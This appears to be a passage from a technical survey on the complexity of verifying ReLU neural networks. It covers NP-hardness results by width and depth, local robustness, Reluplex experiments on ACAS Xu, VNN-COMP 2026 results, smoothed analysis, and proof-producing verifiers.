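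If the inputs are restricted to valid encodings, the network's zeros correspond one to one to the satisfying assignments, so counting the zeros is as hard as counting the assignments. This argument does not extend directly to the whole interval, because the filter can send several inputs to the same encoding. For example, the two-variable formula has two satisfying assignments, but its width-4 network has four zeros: 5/16, 15/16 and the two false zeros just below ¼, which the filter maps to 5/16.

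### Widths below 4

With width 1, every node has only one input, which makes the problem easy, as in the section on limited connections. The output takes exactly the values between N(0) and N(1), so evaluating the network at 0 and 1 is enough to decide reachability.

With width 3, the problem is NP-complete if the inputs are restricted to valid encodings, because the network then needs no penalty. For arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, the complexity is open. Three neurons are too few to carry the penalty through the clause checks. Starting the flag at the penalty instead of at 0 would save a neuron, but Bournez and colleagues report that this fails for some inputs on the steep descents. The shorter statement in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that width 3 is NP-complete holds only for valid encodings.

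Width 2 is open both for encoded and for arbitrary inputs. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that it is NP-hard.

### One input and wide layers

If the layers may be wide, the input doesn't have to be restricted and the proof doesn't need a test for valid encodings. In an extended version of their 2025 paper, Froese and colleagues prove that when the depth may grow, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one unrestricted input can produce a positive output.

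The proof starts from the question of whether a formula has a satisfying assignment with exactly k true variables. If the variables are numbered 0 to n − 1, a k-digit number in base n can list the true ones. For n = 10 and k = 3, the input 472 stands for the assignment that makes only variables 4, 7 and 2 true.

The first hidden layer finds the leading digit with one step function for each of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900. Each step takes two ReLU nodes. For 472, four of the steps equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so the steps sum to 4. The network subtracts 400 and finds the next digit in the next layer. After k layers, it passes all the digits to a second network, which evaluates the formula.

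Inputs such as 399.8 make the first part produce fractional digits. This is harmless because, if no suitable assignment exists, the second network outputs at most 0 for *every* list of k real numbers.

The digits can also be spread over d inputs, which the network reads in parallel, so reading them takes about k/d layers instead of k. With about √k inputs, the depth is also about √k, plus a few layers for the formula. Froese and colleagues use this to show that the exponent Ld in the region-counting method cannot be reduced to a multiple of L + d. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables.

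### Inputs, width and depth

If the depth is fixed, the number of inputs and the width must both grow for the problem to be NP-hard, unless P = NP. With a fixed number of inputs, region counting solves it in polynomial time, and with a fixed width, the network has a bounded number of ReLU nodes. By contrast, growing depth can make the problem NP-hard even when the number of inputs and the width are fixed. In the table, the single input ranges from 0 to 1, and the specifications are simple.

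| inputs | width | hidden layers | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed number | growing | fixed number | polynomial time |
| growing | fixed | fixed number | polynomial time |
| growing | growing | 1 | NP-complete |
| 1 | 1 | growing | polynomial time |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | growing | open |
| 1 | 4 | growing | NP-complete |

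## What the result says about verifying a given network

Verifying a network often means checking whether a small change to one particular input can change the network's answer. The Max-Cut network shows that this problem is NP-hard too.

### Robustness around one input

Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives x the same label as every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. These inputs form a box centred at x. The input specification of the Max-Cut network, 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, is such a box, with centre (½, …, ½) and δ = ½. The output at the centre is 0 because all coordinates are equal there. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether changing each coordinate by at most ½ can raise the output from 0 to k.

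Smaller changes are no easier to check than a change of ½, which is large for inputs between 0 and 1. The output is a sum of distances between inputs, so shrinking the box from ½ to δ multiplies every output by 2δ. If the largest cut of the graph has M edges, the largest output becomes 2δM and the threshold becomes 2δk. For the triangle, M is 2, so with δ = 0.01 the largest output is 0.04. This reaches the threshold for k = 2 but not the threshold of 0.06 for k = 3.

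To turn the network into a classifier, we add a second output with the constant value 2δ(k − ½) and let the larger output determine the label. The second output is larger at the centre. A change of at most δ can flip the label exactly when 2δM > 2δ(k − ½), which means M ≥ k because M is a whole number. Deciding whether an input within δ has a different label is therefore NP-hard for every δ > 0, even with two labels and one hidden layer.

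Measuring robustness exactly is just as hard. The smallest δ for which the output can reach 1 is 1/(2M), or ¼ for the triangle, so an algorithm that computed this δ would also compute M.

### One network and all networks

Unless P = NP, which was still an open question in December 2026, no algorithm answers every instance of REACH in polynomial time.

The theorem does not show that any single network is hard to verify, because it concerns how the work grows over an unlimited family of networks. Reachability for a network with k ReLU nodes can be decided by solving 2ᵏ linear programs, one for each activation pattern. For a given network, 2ᵏ is a fixed number, so this takes polynomial time in the length of the specifications, though it is impractical when k is 300.

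The theorem also does not rule out algorithms that are fast on most instances, or that sometimes return "unknown". It is even compatible with an algorithm that takes 2^(s/1000) steps on instances of size s, which would be fast for many networks of practical size. Experiments are needed to determine how hard real networks are to verify.

### Reluplex in 2017

The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It allows temporary violations of the ReLU equations and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a node active and one with it inactive, only after repairing that node five times.

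Reluplex also tracks the range of values each sum can take. If x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, for example, x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, so a ReLU node with this sum is always active. Such a node is stable in the region, and Reluplex does not need to split on it. Each split narrows the ranges and can make more nodes stable. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting on about 10% of the nodes settled all the others.

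They tested ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Property 1 is the requirement from the first section that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below 1500. Some of the results were:

| property | networks | answer to REACH | total time | total splits | greatest depth of nested splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | no | 110 hours | 1,522,384 | 47 on average |
| 1 | 4 | timeout | | | |
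| 3 | 42 | no | 8 hours | 52,080 | 22 on average |
| 6 | 1 | no | 50 hours | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | | | |
| 8 | 1 | yes | 11 hours | 116,697 | 69 |

The deepest search had 69 nested splits, far fewer than the network's 300 ReLU nodes. The search trees were also much smaller than their depth would allow. A full tree of depth 47 has about 10¹⁴ leaves, but Reluplex needed only about 37,000 splits per network for property 1.

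The size of the region also mattered, since more nodes are stable in a smaller region. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that one ACAS Xu network was robust at a certain input for δ = 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1.

### The 2026 competition

Verification tools have become much faster since then. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests them on instances that each consist of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on the 3,373 instances of the main track. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds on the outputs, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

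| networks | parameters | instances | average time limit | solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| encoded 3-SAT formulas (SAT ReLU) | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 seconds | 100% |
| image classifier VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes | 100% |
| image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 89% |
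| image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |

The ACAS Xu instances use the same ten properties as in 2017. Three tools solved all of them within the time limit, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, and property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours. The hardware is also newer, so better algorithms account for only part of the difference.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, but α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. The sentence classifiers have just one hidden layer, like the networks in Theorem 4.1, with 128 ReLU nodes, and two tools solved all 1,080 of their instances.

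SAT ReLU resembles the hardness proofs even more closely. Its networks encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using one hidden layer and gadgets modelled on the 2017 gadgets. Four tools solved all 100 instances. A network from an NP-hardness proof is only as hard to verify as the formula it encodes is to solve, and ordinary SAT solvers easily solve random formulas of this size.

Trained networks can be harder to verify. One set of 60 instances comes from six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. Before the competition, the set's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and the share was 14% for one classifier. The set deliberately includes 18 of the timeouts and 18 other instances that had taken more than 100 seconds. The best tool solved 38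 of the 60.

The shares of instances solved are not estimates of how often verification succeeds in general. The CIFAR-100 instances, for example, exclude images that a simple method could already verify. A timeout shows only that a particular tool was too slow, and a faster method may exist.

### Does the hardness depend on exact weights?

The hard instances may be artificial because they rely on exact coincidences between weights, which a trained network would not have. Soltanalian tested this idea in July 2026 with the random noise described in the section on one hidden layer. The method, smoothed analysis, assumes the worst possible network but averages the running time over the noise. It had earlier helped explain why the simplex method is fast in practice.

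Soltanalian's model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each parameter, rounds the result to a multiple of 2⁻ᴮ, and limits it to the range from −2 to 2. Here B is the length of the longest number in the instance. The input box and the output threshold stay the same.

The theorem shows that, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, no always-correct verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network, B and 1/σ for every choice the opponent makes. This holds even when σ = 2⁻¹¹ and the original weights are between −1 and 1.

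The proof works only if the gap between the largest noiseless output and the threshold exceeds the effect of the noise. For m clauses, that output is at least m/60 above or below the threshold, and the noise shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, roughly half that margin.

The proof allows the verifier to run out of time on 1% of the noisy networks, and would still work if that figure were 25%, so a few unlucky draws of the noise cannot explain the hardness.

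In experiments with copies of a small network, 128 copies together still gave the correct answer in 99% of cases at a noise level of σ = 0.042, more than 80 times the level in the theorem. At σ = 0.063, adding more copies no longer made the answer reliable.

The result is strong evidence that hardness does not require exact weights. But the noisy network still has the structure of the original, whose connections encode a formula. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not predict how long it takes to verify trained networks. It is unknown whether training produces structures as hard as these.

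The theorem is also about a large region, the box from 0 to 1. Noise can make verification easier on much smaller regions. In the Max-Cut network without noise, every sum is 0 at the centre, so no ReLU node is stable in any box around it, however small. If we add noise with σ = 2⁻¹¹ to the weights and biases, most of the sums at the centre are no longer close to 0. For a graph with 1,000 edges and a box that extends δ = 10⁻⁶ from the centre in each direction, only about 5 of the 2,000 ReLU nodes would remain unstable on average, and 5 unstable nodes have at most 32 activation patterns.

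### Proofs of safety

A violation has a short witness, but if every safe network had a short proof of safety, then NP would equal coNP, as the first section explained. For example, a short proof that the Max-Cut network cannot reach k would also prove that the graph has no cut with k edges.

Some tools in the competition were much better at finding violations than at proving safety. On the SAT ReLU instances, NNV and n2v found a suitable input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not settle any of the 50 unsatisfiable ones.

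The competition rules reflect the same asymmetry. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that proves it. Since 2026, this input has had to meet the input specification exactly. If the output misses its specification by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the input does not count as evidence against a tool that reported safety. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the specification, which could turn a no instance into a yes instance.

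A report that a network is safe is harder to check, and verifiers have bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, therefore extended the verifier Marabou to produce a proof whenever it reports safety.

Their method follows the verifier's case splits. In their example, a network has two inputs and one ReLU node in each of two hidden layers:

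- s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₁ = ReLU(s₁)
- s₂ = −2h₁ and h₂ = ReLU(s₂)
- y = h₂

The inputs satisfy 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof is a tree with three leaves, and each leaf ends in a contradiction:

- If h₁ is inactive, s₁ is at most 0. But x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
- If h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, y is 0. But y must be at least 0.25.
- If both are active, s₂ is at least 0. But s₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −2.

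The verifier doesn't have to explain its reasoning at a leaf in words. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear programs, a system without a solution always has a short certificate: a list of numbers by which to multiply the equations so that their sum contradicts the bounds. For the last leaf, the equations and their multipliers are

- x₁ − x₂ − s₁ = 0, multiplied by −2
- −2h₁ − s₂ = 0, multiplied by 1
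- s₁ − h₁ = 0, multiplied by −2.

They add up to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − s₂ = 0. Within the bounds, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot be 0. A checker only has to multiply, add, compare, and confirm that the tree covers both cases of every split.

Isac and colleagues ran this version of Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu instances. It reported safety for 113 of them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per instance, and writing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average. The checker rejected 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. A slower solver with exact arithmetic confirmed the contradiction in each of these leaves in under 20 seconds. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search.

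These certificates make a proof easy to check, but the proof can still be long. Although each leaf needs only a short list of numbers, the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU nodes. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of safety as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Are there useful classes with fast algorithms?

Sälzer and Lange take their theorems as a sign that useful classes of networks with polynomial-time reachability are unlikely to exist. The evidence supports this for classes that only limit a network's layers, connections or weight values. REACH is NP-hard even for the Max-Cut network, which is about as simple as a network can be in these respects.

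A polynomial algorithm, such as region counting, may also be useless in practice. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes, so the bound on the number of regions is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, which is far too many to check.

Other classes fit the claim less well. The monotone networks with one output from an earlier section are both useful and easy to check over a box. Soltanalian also says that fast algorithms remain possible for special architectures. One example from the competition is the two-level lattice network. It computes several linear functions of its inputs, takes the minimum over each of several sets of these functions, and outputs the largest minimum.

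For such a network, it is easy to check whether y ≥ b. The output y is at least b exactly when all the linear functions in at least one of the sets are at least b, so the check takes one linear program per set.

Deciding whether some input gives y ≤ b, however, is NP-hard. Every set must then contain a function that is at most b, so each set acts as an "or". For inputs between 0 and 1 and b = 0, the set {x₁, 1 − x₁} forces x₁ to be 0 or 1, and the set {1 − x₁, x₂, 1 − x₃} expresses the clause X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ X₃. The lattice networks in the competition avoid this difficulty because they have only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 instances.

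The most useful easy cases depend on the region as well as the network. Checking the activation patterns is fast if only a few ReLU nodes are unstable in the region, however many nodes the network has. A node in the first hidden layer is stable for every δ below 0.3 if, for example, its sum is 3 at the centre of the box and the absolute values of its weights add up to 10. Computing bounds on each node's sum, layer by layer, takes polynomial time, so a verifier can detect many of these cases before searching.
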